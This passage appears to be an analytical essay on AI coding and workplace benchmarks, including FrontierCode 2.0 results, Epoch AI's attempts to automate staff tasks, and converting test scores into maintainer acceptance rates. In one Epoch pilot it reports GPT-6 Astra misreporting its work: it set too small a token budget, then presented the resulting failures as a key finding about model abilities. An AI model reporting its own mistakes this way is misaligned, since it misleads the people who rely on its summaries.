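Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the harder version that followed in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blocking, and a patch that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the criteria the patch meets.

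Most coding benchmarks specify their tasks in detail. One Terminal-Bench task, for example, is to write a faster version of part of a Python library, and the instructions list which features to leave out, which unusual inputs to handle and how much faster the result must be. FrontierCode's instructions are less complete, so the agent has to work out the rest from the codebase. If an issue describes a bug in one function and a neighbouring function has the same bug, a good patch fixes both. These instructions are much closer to the ones a mid-level programmer receives.

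| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Points lower than on version 1.1 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 | 44.2% |

The models are much further apart on version 2.0. Grok 4.7 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 17 points, up from 7 on the earlier version, perhaps because the new tasks require larger changes and have more blocking criteria. The best score has since risen a little, to the 49.1% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2 in its November 2026 announcement, "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2".

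Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% does not measure the share of its patches that maintainers would merge. A model could get the same score by meeting every blocking criterion on half the tasks and earning almost full credit on those, or by meeting them on 70% of tasks and earning 70% of the credit on those. The share of mergeable patches would be very different in the two cases.

The standard may also be higher than most employers set. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding cases that the original had missed. Many competent programmers' patches might lose marks here, just as maintainers in METR's study rejected a third of the human-written patches. A mid-level programmer's score on the same tasks would make the 49.1% figure much easier to interpret.

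Cognition sells a coding agent and also chooses the tasks and criteria, so outside checks matter. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the earlier version, rates it "Not enough info".

### Epoch AI tries to replace its own staff

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his tasks over to AI as a test, and it failed all of them. He expected that to change before the end of the decade.

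In October, Epoch AI ran a larger test, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the same background information as a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

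In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria when graded by the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. Hong and colleagues count this as a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

The unmet criteria were often the important ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which could have misled a manager who read only the summary.

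Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November round and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability, so the index would not have predicted this 17-point difference. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the results depend a lot on which professional the models are compared with.

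The models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they rated their own output above better work by people. This bias makes it harder to remove the supervisor, because a model that can't identify its weaker work can't be relied on to decide when the work is finished.

Programming was only part of this test. Hong and colleagues found that models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to infer a style from examples or make a judgement. The 82% is therefore probably too pessimistic for routine programming. Epoch AI had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks once models can do them makes models more likely to fail all the remaining ones.

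Results like these become outdated quickly. The best average rose 17 points between October and November, if the two rounds are comparable. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that range from web applications to architecture and animation, the best model completed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). If a trial takes half a year to run and publish, its readers will usually have stopped using the models it tested.

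### How much to subtract from a test score

The maintainers' review provides a rough correction for forecasts based on automatically scored tests. The models' adjusted acceptance rate averaged 32% and their test score averaged 56%, a ratio of about 0.57. At that ratio, a model that passes the tests on 80% of similar repairs would have an adjusted acceptance rate of about 46%.

The correction can also be expressed as a delay. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the test score on these 95 tasks rose from 32% to 66%, or about 28 points a year. At that rate, a 24-point gap takes just over ten months to close. If acceptance rises 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, as METR's uncertain trend suggests, the gap takes about 16 months to close.

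Time horizons need a similar adjustment. For an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%, a model would have to pass the tests 87.5% of the time, because 57% of 87.5% is 50%. If a model has a 50% horizon of 256 minutes and its log-odds of success fall by 0.5 with each doubling of task length, it would reach 87.5% on tasks about 17 minutes long. Those tasks are 3.9 doublings shorter, because the log-odds of 87.5% are ln 7, or 1.95. At METR's doubling time of 130.8 days, models would need nearly 17 months to make up the difference.

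The correction for maintainers' standards is ten to 17 months. In surveys, AI researchers' dates for simple Python programs were up to eight years too late, so a forecaster in March 2023 who ignored maintainers' standards would have made a smaller mistake than one who relied on those surveys.

The correction is based on small repairs, though; the human versions changed about 17 lines on average. Reviewers have more to object to in larger changes, and a model is more likely to produce the wrong code from a vague request, so the delay is probably longer for a mid-level programmer's harder assignments. Newer models may need a smaller correction, since code quality was improving by the end of METR's study. Applying the 57% to Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified gives 55%, but that assumes its passing patches are no more acceptable than those of models from 2024 and 2025.
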